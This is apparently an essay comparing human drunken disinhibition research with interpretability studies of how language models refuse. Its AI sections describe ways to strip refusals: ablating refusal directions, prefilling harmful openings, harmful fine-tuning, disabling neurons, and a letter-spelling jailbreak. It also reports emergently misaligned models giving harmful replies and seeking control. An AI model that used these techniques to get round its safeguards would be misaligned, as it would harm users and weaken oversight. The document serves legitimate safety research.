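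Real puzzles are easier to get right than the formula implies, because people can check their work and one lapse of attention may spoil several neighbouring steps that the formula treats as separate. Even so, how selective a loss appears depends on the margins, the number of steps and the scale of measurement. The same is true when researchers add noise to a language model.

That flexibility is also a weakness of the general-weakening view, because someone who can choose the margins after seeing the results can explain almost any result. A fairer test would use reasoning problems that themselves prompt a habitual wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. General weakening should hurt performance on such problems more than on equally difficult ones without a tempting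 wrong answer, whereas damage to a circuit that only stops movements should affect both kinds equally, if at all.

At least one result counts against the simplest version of this view. A weaker control signal should make a conflicting display harder to deal with, but Riedel and colleagues found no increase in interference at 80 mg%. Counting a few digits may be so easy that a moderate loss of control doesn't noticeably affect performance, but that explanation needs a measurement to support it.

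### Alcohol and narrowed attention

A weaker control signal should push people towards their habits. In *Alcohol Myopia*, Steele and Josephs (1990) proposed instead that alcohol narrows attention, so that the most noticeable cues guide drinkers' behaviour and they take in less of everything else. Provocation and temptation are usually immediate, while the reasons for restraint, such as embarrassment the next morning, are more distant, so narrowed attention usually makes drinkers less restrained. But if the most noticeable cue is a reason for caution, drinkers should become more restrained than sober people.

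The theory grew out of Steele and Southwick's (1985) review, *Alcohol and social behavior I*, which combined 34 studies of 12 social behaviours, including aggression and self-disclosure. They rated whether each test put participants under strong pressure both to act and to hold back, and checked their ratings against those of independent judges. Drinkers behaved one standard deviation more extremely than sober participants when this conflict was strong, but only 0.1 standard deviations more extremely when it was weak. If behaviour follows a normal distribution, the average drinker was more extreme than 84% of sober participants in high-conflict tests and 54% in low-conflict tests. The effect of conflict also grew with the dose of alcohol.

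*Why Some but Not Others?* (Gleason, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 26 men who have sex with men, 11 of whom thought that alcohol affected the sexual risks they took. Those 11 generally worried about infection, while the 15 who reported no effect mostly did not. Alcohol cannot reduce reluctance in someone who has none. These are the men's own impressions of their behaviour, but they fit Steele and Southwick's result.

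Alcohol could produce the same pattern by impairing a separate inhibitory mechanism, since the damage would show only where people had something to inhibit. The narrowed-attention view's prediction that alcohol can increase restraint separates the two explanations better, because a weakened inhibitory mechanism should never make anyone more cautious.

The psychologist Tara MacDonald and three colleagues tested the narrowed-attention view in bars in Calgary, as Boulware (2000) reports in *Safety in a glass?*. Patrons received a hand stamp with either a message such as "AIDS Kills" or a smiley face. They took a breath test, read about a sexual encounter and answered questions about what they would do. Drunk patrons with a smiley face were more likely than sober people to say they would have unsafe sex, but drunk patrons with the "AIDS Kills" stamp were half as likely as sober people to say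 they would have sex without a condom.

Patrons in a bar choose how much to drink, so the drunk and sober groups may have differed in other ways. But a general difference in caution would not explain why the difference between them reversed with the stamp. A weaker control signal would not fully explain the reversal either. A reminder of the risk might make drunk people as cautious as sober people, but there is no obvious reason why it should make them more cautious. The main limitation is that MacDonald's team measured intentions on a questionnaire, and people may not act as they say they will.

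In experiments on aggression, participants usually believe they are competing against someone in a test of reaction time, and before each round they choose how strong an electric shock the opponent will get for losing. *Effects of Alcohol on Human Aggression* (Bushman and Cooper, 1990) reviews one experiment in which drinkers gave much stronger shocks than participants given a placebo, a difference of 0.93 standard deviations. When the experimenters established a norm of low aggression, the difference disappeared. The drinkers could evidently still restrain themselves when the situation gave them a clear reason to.

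Distraction can have a similar effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *The End of Barroom Brawls* describes a 2007 study in which Giancola and Corman had some participants remember a sequence of four items while they competed. Drinkers with this extra task gave weaker shocks than participants who had a placebo. The International Society for Research on Aggression's *Alcohol Causes Aggression. Can It Reduce Aggression Too?* reports that a later experiment by Gallagher and Parrott found the same and also measured attention. Distracted drinkers tended to look away from aggressive words, while undistracted drinkers were somewhat drawn to them. On the separate-mechanism view, distraction might remove the urge that needs inhibiting and reduce drinkers' aggression to the sober level, but this would not explain why it fell below that level.

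Some results fit the theory less well. In a second experiment by Giancola and Corman, remembering fewer or more than four items did not reduce aggression. In an earlier study from Bushman and Cooper's review, researchers told some participants to attend to the opponent's provocation. Compared with no instruction, this increased alcohol's effect on the length of the shocks but reduced its effect on their strength. The theory is most convincing when researchers measure attention directly, because otherwise they can decide which cue was salient after seeing what people did.

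Alcohol also has effects that do not seem to require competition for attention. *Stress response dampening effects of alcohol* cites research in which a blood alcohol level of 0.07% or more strongly reduced negative emotional responses even when participants had nothing to distract them. A person who feels less anxious may hold back less for that reason alone. Narrowed attention does not easily explain the results of the stopping tasks either. Nikolaou and colleagues' participants took longer to stop after drinking, even though the signal to stop was a red arrow in the middle of the screen, a highly salient cue that they probably still saw.

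### What people expect alcohol to do

Some researchers doubt that alcohol itself causes most drunken misbehaviour. In *Drunken Comportment* (1969), Craig MacAndrew and the anthropologist Robert Edgerton argued that people learn from their society how to act when drunk, and that many societies treat drinking as time out from the usual rules. They described the Camba of eastern Bolivia, who drank spirits of almost 90% alcohol until they passed out but did not become violent or sexually forward. Even where drunken people did behave badly, they usually stayed within limits. They might fight only with certain people, or break only minor rules. Someone with no working inhibition probably could not be so selective.

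Room and Collins assembled similar evidence in *Alcohol and Disinhibition*. Eighteenth-century Americans thought that drink made people clumsy, and the belief that it made them vicious or violent arose only in the nineteenth century. On the Pacific island of Truk, the anthropologist Mac Marshall found that drunken violence came from people in particular social roles. Drunkenness can also serve as an excuse. In *Alcohol and Sexual Assault*, Abbey, Zawacki and colleagues (2001) cite one set of interviews in which 62% of college men who had committed date rape attributed it to their drinking. They add that some men may get drunk to have that excuse.

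Psychologists use a balanced placebo design to separate the effect of alcohol from the effect of believing one has drunk it. Half the participants expect alcohol and half do not, and within each half, only some get it. People who drink alcohol without knowing it show the effect of the drug alone, and people who wrongly think they are drinking it show the effect of belief alone. Room expected such experiments to show that belief matters more than the drug. Bushman and Cooper's review, which combined 30 experiments on aggression in male social drinkers, gives little support to this. Effects are in standard deviations, and positive numbers mean that the first group was more aggressive.

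| Comparison | What differs | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowingly drank alcohol v. neither drank nor expected it | Drug and belief | 0.25 | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| Knowingly drank alcohol v. placebo | Drug, when both groups expect alcohol | 0.61 | 0.51 to 0.70 |
| Unknowingly drank alcohol v. neither drank nor expected it | Drug, when neither group expects alcohol | 0.06 | −0.17 to 0.29 |
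| Placebo v. neither drank nor expected it | Belief alone | 0.10 | −0.10 to 0.29 |

Neither belief alone nor alcohol alone had a clear effect. The comparison for alcohol alone is probably a weak test of the drug, because people notice when they are properly drunk, so experimenters can hide only fairly small doses from them. It also included only four studies. Abbey and colleagues conclude from research of this kind that alcohol's effect on aggression is mainly pharmacological.

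The gap between the first two rows is odd, because if a placebo did nothing, alcohol should have the same effect against either comparison group. In studies that included all three groups, people given a placebo were, if anything, slightly less aggressive than those who expected no alcohol, by 0.10 standard deviations. Bushman and Cooper suggest that the taste and smell of alcohol may trigger a learned bodily reaction that opposes the drug, and that a placebo triggers this reaction without the drug. In *Understanding alcohol expectancy effects*, Testa and Abbey propose that people who think they have been drinking compensate by watching the situation more carefully. Under either explanation, comparing alcohol with a placebo would overstate alcohol's effect.

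Experimenters' expectations may also matter. When experimenters knew who had been drinking, drinkers were 0.46 standard deviations more aggressive than people who neither drank alcohol nor expected to. When experimenters did not know, the difference was −0.13, with a confidence interval that included zero. The effect also depended on whether the procedure allowed a non-aggressive response. Compared with the same group, drinkers were 0.56 standard deviations more aggressive when it did not, but only 0.04 when it did. Drinkers in these experiments were therefore not simply unable to restrain themselves.

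Culture and expectation help explain which rules drunk people break and why the same dose has such different results in different places. They explain laboratory findings less well. In Nikolaou and colleagues' study, drinkers were slower to cancel a keypress than people given a placebo, and a social custom is unlikely to explain a delay of a few hundredths of a second. Steele and Southwick also found that the effect of conflict did not depend on what people expected from alcohol. The cultural account explains even less about sleep loss and brain injury, since few societies relax their rules for people who have had a stroke or a sleepless night.

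## The view that AI refusal is a thin layer added late in training

A pretrained language model also has a kind of prepotent response, which is to answer. In the text it learned from, answers often follow questions, so an answer is often a likely continuation of a request, even when it could do harm. Safety fine-tuning later counters this tendency for a small class of requests. On the added-layer view, refusal is a thin layer over the older tendency, and anything that weakens the layer should let that tendency show again, much as Jackson thought dissolution released the lower levels of the nervous system.

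Calling refusal "thin" could mean that it depends on a few patterns in the activations, on the first few words of a reply, or on a few neurons. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. A small mechanism may also be dependable, just as a small valve can close a large pipe. To support the view, researchers have to show both that the mechanism behind refusal is small and that refusal is easy to lose.

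### The refusal direction

At each point in a text, a model's activations form a long list of numbers, *x*. A direction is a second list, *r*, that describes a pattern across them. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the strength of the pattern:

strength = Σ*ᵢ* *rᵢxᵢ*

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models with publicly available weights. In each model they found a direction, or pattern of internal activity, that was strong when the model read harmful requests and weak when it read harmless ones. When they removed this direction, the models largely stopped refusing. When they strengthened it, the models refused harmless requests as well. One model, asked how yoga benefits the body, declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. These effects show that the direction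 helps cause refusal rather than merely accompanying it.

The models' other abilities hardly changed. These are the scores, in per cent, of the largest model from each family before and after the removal:

| Model | Exam questions | Mathematical word problems | Questions about common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
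| Llama-2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama-3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

The word problems are the best test of reasoning here, and Llama-3's score on them fell by less than half a point, though it had plenty of room to fall further. Only the scores in the last column fell for every model. Arditi and colleagues point out that the questions in that column cover stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

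This is a much cleaner dissociation than anyone has found in drunk people, but it partly results from how Arditi and colleagues chose each direction. They selected it from many candidates, and one criterion was that removing it should change little else. Their result shows that refusal is separable from reasoning, but not that refusal would fail first if something disturbed the whole network, as alcohol disturbs the whole brain.

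*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) offers some evidence of the reverse pattern. Its experiment switched off neurons important for reasoning, and the model reasoned much worse but refused about as well as before. Together with Arditi and colleagues' result, this looks like a double dissociation, although the two experiments used different tests. The finding suggests that refusal needs little reasoning, perhaps because a model can learn to react to surface signs of harm. That fits the idea of a thin layer, but it also means that refusal can outlast reasoning when the damage is to neurons that reasoning depends on.

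The single direction also did not account for all refusals. Chat models often receive standing instructions from their developer before a conversation starts. With its refusal direction removed, Llama-2 70B complied with 63% of another set of harmful requests when it had no such instructions, but with only 4% when it had them.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for further directions and found many. In all the models they tested, they could find up to five directions, *b*₁ to *b*₅, that controlled refusal both separately and in combination:

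*r* = λ₁*b*₁ + λ₂*b*₂ + … + λ₅*b*₅, where no λ is negative

These combinations form a cone. The five directions are at right angles to each other, but this doesn't make them independent, because later layers mix the activations and removing one direction early in the network can weaken another further on. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore used a stricter test, in which removing either of two directions had to leave the other's strength unchanged in every layer. Several directions passed and still affected refusal, though those found later had less effect. In a small Gemma model, removing four or more of them together affected refusal more than removing the original direction.

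The researchers used the same example replies to find every direction, which they note may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. Even so, refusal evidently doesn't depend on a single direction. It still occupies a small part of the network, since five directions are few compared with the 1,536 to 5,120 numbers in an activation list in the Qwen models they used. The finding is more relevant to how fragile refusal is, because if several mechanisms contribute, a disturbance that disables one may leave the others working.

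### The first few words of a reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, looked at where in a reply safety training has its effect. They took harmful answers to 330 requests and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare, at each token, the probabilities from a safety-trained model with those from its pretrained version. Moskovitz and colleagues used the same measure for an agent's departure from its default. In both Llama-2 and Gemma, the divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that, which means that once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model predicted the next words much as the pretrained model did.

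Qi and colleagues then gave the pretrained models the opening words of a refusal and let them continue. Llama-2 7B without safety training produced harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its reply had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma 7B the figure fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. People who begin by declining rarely go on to comply, and a model can learn that pattern from ordinary text, so safety training has to teach little more than how to begin a refusal.

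The training methods encourage this shortcut. People who write example replies don't write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. When developers instead reward or penalise the model's own replies, nearly all its replies to harmful requests soon begin with a refusal, so developers rarely penalise it for continuing a harmful one. This is like practising go/no-go trials, which require not starting a response, and almost never practising the stop-signal task, which requires stopping one already under way.

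When a reply already contained the start of a harmful answer, the share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to more than half. Further training on harmful examples changed the models' predictions most for the first few tokens, and in Llama-2 7B it raised the share of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9% within six updates of the weights. This is good evidence that refusal in these models was shallow and easy to lose.

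Different training can reduce this shallowness, though. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in planned stages made models suppress harmful text far into a reply. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the suppression was 2.7 times as strong as after standard training, averaged across models. Qi and colleagues' result therefore reflects a common training method that developers can change. It may also reveal little about what a model registers internally, because *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that internal signs of recognising harm grew clearer as a harmful reply went on.

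Jianwei Li and Jung-Eun Kim of North Carolina State University have proposed a broader account, the superficial safety alignment hypothesis. It holds that safety training teaches an otherwise unsafe model to choose between fulfilling a request and refusing it. According to NC State's *Researchers Pioneer New Technique to Stop LLMs from Giving Users Unsafe Responses*, the model in effect classifies each request as safe or unsafe before it starts to answer, and does not revisit that decision. Li gives the example of someone who asks how to steal money. A model will probably refuse, but is more likely to comply if the person adds that the money will help people.

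Li and Kim also argue that a few neurons are enough to make this choice. When they kept those neurons fixed during further training, the model learned its new task and still behaved safely. That supports the claim that the mechanism is small and suggests that further training often removes refusals by altering a particular part of the network.

If Li and Kim are right, once a model has begun to refuse, there is little left to suppress, because a harmful answer is no longer a likely continuation after "I cannot". A dinner guest holding back a remark, by contrast, may have to keep doing so all evening. In this respect, refusal is closer to Werner and colleagues' idea that people avoid a response by doing something else than to the idea of a brake.

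### Circuits that oppose an older tendency

So far the evidence concerns how small and shallow refusal is. The added-layer view also claims that refusal opposes something older, and Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, tested that claim more directly. They started from the logit gap, which measures how strongly a model leans towards refusal just before it produces its first token:

*F* = average logit of refusal tokens − average logit of compliance tokens

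Suppose "I" and "Sorry" have logits of 14 and 12, and "Sure" and "Here" have logits of 6 and 4. The averages are 13 and 5, so the gap between them, *F*, is 8, and the model is about 3,000 times as likely to start with "I" or "Sorry" as with "Sure" or "Here". A positive *F* predicts that the model will refuse, and a negative *F* predicts that it will comply. This prediction was right for 94% to 100% of harmful requests in three model families.

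Liu and colleagues then looked for the neurons (individual units within a layer) that contributed most to the gap. In Qwen3-4B, 50 of about 350,000 stood out, all in the last fifth of the network. Disabling them reduced the gap by 64% on the 16 requests used to find them and by 57% on 200 new ones. Disabling 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%. Of the 50 neurons, 22 promoted refusal and 28 suppressed compliance, and the two groups worked almost independently. The rival theories of human restraint emphasise either supporting the right response or suppressing the wrong one, whereas this network apparently does both.

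Liu and colleagues applied the same method to seven other behaviours in the same model. Only one, resisting a user's false claims, also depended on the neurons the method picked out. Disabling the equivalent neurons for factual recall, arithmetic, writing code, choosing a language, using tools or reasoning step by step had no effect. They suggest that pretraining leaves a model inclined to comply and to agree, and that later training opposes both tendencies through a small group of late neurons. They call such a group an opposition circuit, and say that without it the older tendency returns.

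Liu and colleagues asked a smaller Qwen model to confirm that the capital of France is London. Normally it said no and gave the right answer. With ten neurons disabled, it began "Yes, that is correct", then explained that London is the capital of the United Kingdom and that the capital of France is Paris. The tendency to agree determined the opening words, but disabling the neurons had not removed the knowledge that contradicted them.

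This experiment is probably the best evidence for the added-layer view because it compares refusal with other behaviours under the same treatment. But opposition to a pretraining tendency doesn't fully explain the pattern. Liu and colleagues say that tool use in Qwen also goes against such a tendency, yet disabling its neurons had no effect. They therefore add a second condition, that the opposition must be concentrated in neurons of the kind they studied.

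The word "layer" is also misleading. When Liu and colleagues compared a pretrained Qwen model with its chat version, they found no detectable change in the weights of the neurons they had identified. The changes were in the attention weights, which control how information moves between tokens. Later training seems to have sent new signals through existing neurons. The pretrained model also already leaned slightly towards refusal. Its gap was about 4, against about 16 after training, so training strengthened an existing tendency.

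In this comparison, disabling 50 neurons reduced the gap by 61% in Qwen3-4B, by 39% in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, and not at all in Gemma-2-9B. Liu and colleagues think that Llama carries more of the signal along connections that bypass these neurons. In Gemma-2, a step that rescales each layer's output seems to protect refusal when the neurons are disabled. A small effect may only mean that the mechanism is elsewhere in the model, as in Llama-2, where work by Zhou and colleagues, cited by Liu's team, traced much of refusal to particular attention components. Still, safety training does not always make refusal depend on a few neurons.

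### Changing the wording without changing the decision

A smaller logit gap does not necessarily produce a harmful reply. If the gap in the earlier example fell by 64%, from 8 to 2.9, the refusal words would still be about 18 times as likely as the compliance words. A reply can also open with a word from neither group. Liu and colleagues tested the model's actual replies by disabling the 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B and giving it 520 harmful requests.

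The response format changed in 80% of cases, but the model produced harmful content in only three cases, each time with a disclaimer. In 296 cases it still declined, but replaced "I'm unable to assist with that request" with a warning that the act was illegal or unethical and a discussion of the consequences. Liu and colleagues found such warnings even after disabling 500 neurons, and attribute them to knowledge from pretraining.

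Another 96 responses were harder to classify. Some began as an article or a story on the harmful subject before changing course, so the count of three may somewhat understate compliance. In a separate test on the original 16 requests, Liu and colleagues counted 12 of 14 refusals as changing to compliance. That result is hard to reconcile with 3 in 520, unless the smaller test counted warnings as compliance.

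Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, found a similar separation in Gemma-2-9B, the model in which disabling 50 neurons had no effect. When asked to reveal its hidden instructions, the model normally declines by mentioning that it is a language model. When they strengthened the pattern associated with harmful requests, it still refused more than 80% of the time but talked about danger and harm instead. Such words rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, while random patterns of the same size gave no more than 2.2. They tested only ten prompts, though the wording shifted in this way on all of them.

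The two kinds of refusal could also be weakened separately. Disabling one set of internal features reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals to reveal instructions at 100%. Disabling another set reduced refusals to reveal instructions to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. Part of that second drop was again a change in wording, because many outright refusals became evasions that still revealed nothing.

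The wording of a refusal is therefore easier to remove than the decision to refuse, at least in these two models. Someone who counted stock phrases would have concluded that Qwen3-4B had mostly stopped refusing when it was still declining most requests. But the decision to refuse can fail too. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction and used a second model to check for harmful content, they found plenty of it. Models also differ in how they behave before refusal training. In Qi and colleagues' study, the pretrained Llama-2 and Gemma models answered most harmful requests, whereas the pretrained Qwen model answered slightly fewer than half, perhaps because its developers had filtered its pretraining text.

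### Emergent misalignment as lowered inhibitions

Some people have used the added-layer view to explain a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write code with security flaws and not mention them. As Giordani (2025) recounts in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, the model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, sometimes giving toxic or harmful replies. Training on the same flawed code had no such effect when the user in the examples asked for it for teaching purposes.

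A 2025 Alignment Forum post, *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, proposed that the model was "losing its inhibitions" rather than turning malicious. On this hypothesis, the narrow training had broken the controls that OpenAI had added to a text predictor, and the predictor's older behaviour was coming back. The post described a repeat of the training, which produced a model that seemed oddly human. When told to act drunk, the model hiccupped, apologised for slurring and lost its way in the story of Oedipus. When a user who said she was Muslim asked about God, it replied as if it were Muslim too.

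To test the idea, they chose prompts on which they expected people and GPT-4o to differ. In some, the user claimed to be a devout man or woman of one of five faiths, with Jedi as a control, and asked what the model thought of God. Another prompt told the model to act drunk and say what excited it most. They collected 100 responses from ordinary GPT-4o and 100 from the retrained model, then had ordinary GPT-4o estimate the probability that a person had written each one. It rated the retrained model's responses as far more likely to be human. On the religious prompts, the difference was significant for every faith except Jedi, though it was small for Buddhists.

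An author of the original paper replied under the post that the comparison was wrong. All the retrained models had become less coherent than GPT-4o, including the control model trained to write secure code, which had not become misaligned. The post therefore needed to explain the difference between the insecure-code model and the controls. The post's authors had already conceded that the secure-code model did not fit their hypothesis. They had not measured whether its answers also sounded more human, so the change they found might follow from any further training. Sounding human is also only an indirect sign of lost restraint, since a refusal can sound human too.

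Giordani looked for more direct evidence inside a Qwen coding model, comparing the pretrained version, the chat version and a chat version retrained on insecure code. The pretrained and retrained versions gave a similar, fairly high probability to a reply about wanting to kill people, while the ordinary chat version gave it a much lower one. The retrained model's activations resembled those of the chat version in its early layers but moved closer to those of the pretrained version in deeper layers. This would be expected if training on insecure code had undone the chat training.

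Giordani's paper is the best support so far for the lowered-inhibitions reading, but like the post, it does not include a model retrained on secure code, which might have drifted in the same way. Giordani also measured the drift while the models processed insecure code, which the retrained model had been retrained on, so some of the drift may reflect that training and not a general loss of restraint.

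In a later talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley's co-author Owain Evans reported that pretrained models also became misaligned after the same kind of narrow training. This is harder to reconcile with the thin-layer view, because these models had not yet been trained as assistants and so had no added layer to lose. The work was at an early stage, and the Qwen results suggest that pretrained models may have some reluctance of their own. Even so, losing a late layer can't be the only cause of emergent misalignment.

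OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) offers a different explanation. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people, including careless and dishonest ones, and training on bad examples strengthens an internal feature corresponding to a misaligned character. On this account, that training gives the model a new tendency, or at least strengthens an existing one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz similarly observed in *On Emergent Misalignment* that the model did more than reverse what its safety training had targeted, and seemed to say whatever would sound most evil.

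How a model misbehaves also depends on its training data. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, whereas those trained on incorrect advice make directly harmful recommendations. If both kinds of training only removed the same restraint, both should reveal the same older behaviour. A follower of Jackson could reply that the behaviour released varies with circumstances, but this makes the hypothesis as hard to refute in models as it was in drunk people. The paper's benchmark therefore measures refusal, coherence and ability separately from misbehaviour, and compares each retrained model with a control trained on matching harmless data.

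## The view that comparing refusal with human inhibition misleads

The resemblance between the added-layer view and Jackson's account of the brain may be superficial. A drunk guest and a jailbroken model (one that a user has tricked into complying) both do something they normally wouldn't, but the two failures may have nothing else in common.

### A refusal is a response

A no-go trial requires the participant not to press a key. A chat model has no equivalent option, because the program that runs it always picks a next token, whatever scores the model gives the possible tokens. Refusing and complying are therefore both "go" responses, and refusing is more like pressing the left key instead of the right one than like pressing neither.

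Refusals also vary in ways that a cancelled movement does not. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that models refuse for different reasons and in noticeably different styles. A model can also withhold help without refusing. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues describe a model that answered a multiple-choice question correctly, but chose a wrong answer when an added sentence suggested that the user would do harm with the right one. Inhibition alone cannot explain this, because blocking the right answer would not supply a wrong one.

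A language model also has no race between a go process and a stop process. It finishes all its layers before the program picks a token, so the words that begin a refusal and those that begin compliance get their scores at the same moment. Nothing in the model corresponds to the SSRT. The argument that stopping is fragile because it has only a fifth of a second to work therefore does not apply to a model's refusal.

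This objection is much weaker against the general-weakening view. Cohen and colleagues' Stroop network has no stop process either, and it selects between colour names roughly as a chat model selects between "Sorry" and "Sure". Language models may, however, lack a control signal that they can turn up when a task gets harder. *Unable to Forget* (2025) found that models retrieved information less accurately as interference increased, until they almost always failed. It attributes this to the attention mechanism, which filters a model's input but, unlike the prefrontal cortex, can't strengthen the filter on demand. That explanation is inferred from the models' answers, though, and some models do much better on tests of distraction when they can write out their reasoning first.

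There is also a partial parallel with stopping. Each word a model produces becomes part of its input, and the model can't take it back. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of four other words, then asked the model to put the letters together and explain how to make one. The model spelled out the word, began to explain, and refused only in the next sentence.

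The longer account on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread follows the answer word by word. After "To make a bomb," the model had about a 5% chance of switching to a refusal. After the next word, about 30% of continuations still avoided specific instructions. But once the model had named one ingredient, it nearly always kept listing them until the end of the sentence or clause. Anthropic attributes this to internal features (activity patterns that correspond to particular concepts) that favour grammatical, consistent text.

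A stop signal that arrives late has a similar effect, because a response gets harder to cancel as it progresses. But the model gets another chance to stop at every new sentence, while a person can't undo a key press. In its first error, the model produced the word letter by letter without combining the letters into the concept of a bomb, which is more like missing the stop signal than failing to stop after noticing it.

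### Inhibition tests on language models

If refusal drew on a general ability to inhibit, models that refuse reliably should also do well on inhibition tests. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 models with publicly available weights and compared the results with published human data. In its go/no-go task, the model reads a colour word and answers PRESS for the go colour and WITHHOLD otherwise, so even in this inhibition test the model withholds a response by producing a word.

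They also used a Stroop task, with a label in place of the ink colour, and a flanker task, in which the model has to identify the middle symbol in a row and ignore its neighbours. The last column covers the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters.

| Measure | People | All models | Difference in points (95% interval) | Difference in the nine largest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on no-go trials | 21.4% | 25.4% | 4.0 (−6.5 to 19.1) | −21.4 |
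| Extra errors with conflict, Stroop | 5.1 points | 37.1 points | 32.0 (24.7 to 44.8) | 4.3 |
| Extra errors with conflict, flanker | 5.9 points | 12.5 points | 6.5 (−0.6 to 13.7) | 10.0 |

On the go/no-go task, the models as a group were not clearly different from people, and none of the nine largest made a single false alarm. Some of the smaller models probably weren't doing the task at all. Among the 45 that pressed reliably more often for go signals than for no-go signals, the false-alarm rate was about 5 percentage points below the human rate. On the Stroop task, when the word and colour conflicted, the 54 models wrongly answered with the word 37.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for people. Most of that gap disappeared in the nine largest models, and the interval for the remaining difference includes zero.

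The models also had no time limit, and recent trials stayed in view. Without a fast pace to make pressing habitual, a perfect score shows that a model can follow the rule but is weak evidence that it can overcome a prepotent response. Hou and colleagues did not give the text versions to people, so some of the differences may be due to the change of format.

Psychologists group these three tasks as tests of cognitive control. If the tasks measured one ability in models, a model's scores on two of them should help predict its score on the third. Hou and colleagues first predicted each score from a model's general performance, which depended heavily on its size. Adding the model's scores on tasks from the same psychological group reduced the prediction error by only 3%, with an interval from −5.9% to 6.0%, and about one in seven random groupings did at least as well. This result gives no reason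 to treat a model's "inhibition" as a single ability, though the tasks may still have something in common in models.

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, reached a harsher verdict on models' attention. Their six main models could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, when people typically manage about seven. Yet on flanker trials with conflicting letters they were right only 40% to 60% of the time, which is about what guessing would give, while people are right 93% to 96% of the time. The average flanker result in *CogBattery* looks milder mainly because 36 of its 54 models did not reliably beat guessing even when the neighbouring symbols agreed, so conflict could hardly make them worse. In the other 18, conflict added about 38 points of errors.

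Models can fail an inhibition test for reasons other than weak inhibition, although some researchers have taken such failures as evidence of it. Han, Song and colleagues, in *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning*, compared models with infants who repeat a previously rewarded action after the situation has changed. De Langis and colleagues also used a card-sorting task, in which participants work out a sorting rule from feedback and the rule changes without warning. Someone who can't inhibit the old rule will keep sorting by it. Healthy adults made this error on 12% of trials and the models on at most 10%, although the models did much worse overall. The models mostly failed to learn any rule, so they had no old rule to inhibit.

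Written reasoning helped the models handle distraction but helped little with card sorting. It raised accuracy on conflicting flanker trials from 47% to 91% for a small Llama model and from 64% to 98.5% for a larger Qwen model, though the models sometimes wrote thousands of tokens to answer a question that people answer in half a second.

Stroop results also depend on which methods a model is allowed to use. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, found that leading models failed as the list of words grew longer. Neuroscience News reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91% on very short lists to 15% on lists of 40 words. But according to TechRadar, GPT-5 could do the task flawlessly in its "Thinking" mode by writing and running code. This let it avoid the conflict between word and colour, which a person in a Stroop experiment cannot do.

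None of these studies measured refusals. But one of de Langis and colleagues' six models was Gemma-2-9B, which refused all the harmful requests in Khindkar and Povarova's experiment before they altered it. Apparently a model that can't ignore the letters beside its target can still refuse reliably. This is only weak evidence that laboratory inhibition and safety refusal are unrelated in models, because it comes from two small experiments on a single model. Models may be similar to people in this respect, since people's scores on inhibition tasks are also a poor measure of their self-control in daily life.

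### Refusals that come before safety training

*Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested the assumption behind the added-layer view, that models learn to refuse late in training. It gave 100 harmful requests to three pretrained models and to the chat models built from them. The pretrained models refused 48% of the requests and the chat models 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the pretrained models were not just declining at random. Removing the refusal direction stopped two of the three pretrained models from refusing, which suggests that later training strengthened an existing mechanism.

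Commenters objected that these models had not learned from ordinary web text alone. Google had filtered unsafe material out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, for example, and recent web text may contain ChatGPT's refusals. The third model, LLaMA 1, is a better test because its data is older than ChatGPT. It also refused about half the requests, but its refusals were blunter than those of its chat version, and removing the refusal direction did not stop them. It may also have been less capable than the other two models.

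In another test described in the comments, Pythia 12B, also a pretrained model, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers as "User" and "Assistant". When the prompt also described the assistant as helpful and polite, the model refused all of them, though often by claiming to be unable to help. The weights were the same in both cases, but the added description changed the kind of speaker whose words the model was predicting. One commenter suspected that a "henchman" would be less scrupulous than an "assistant". On this reading, a refusal is part of a role, as when an actor plays a butler who turns down a request, rather than the suppression of an urge to say yes.

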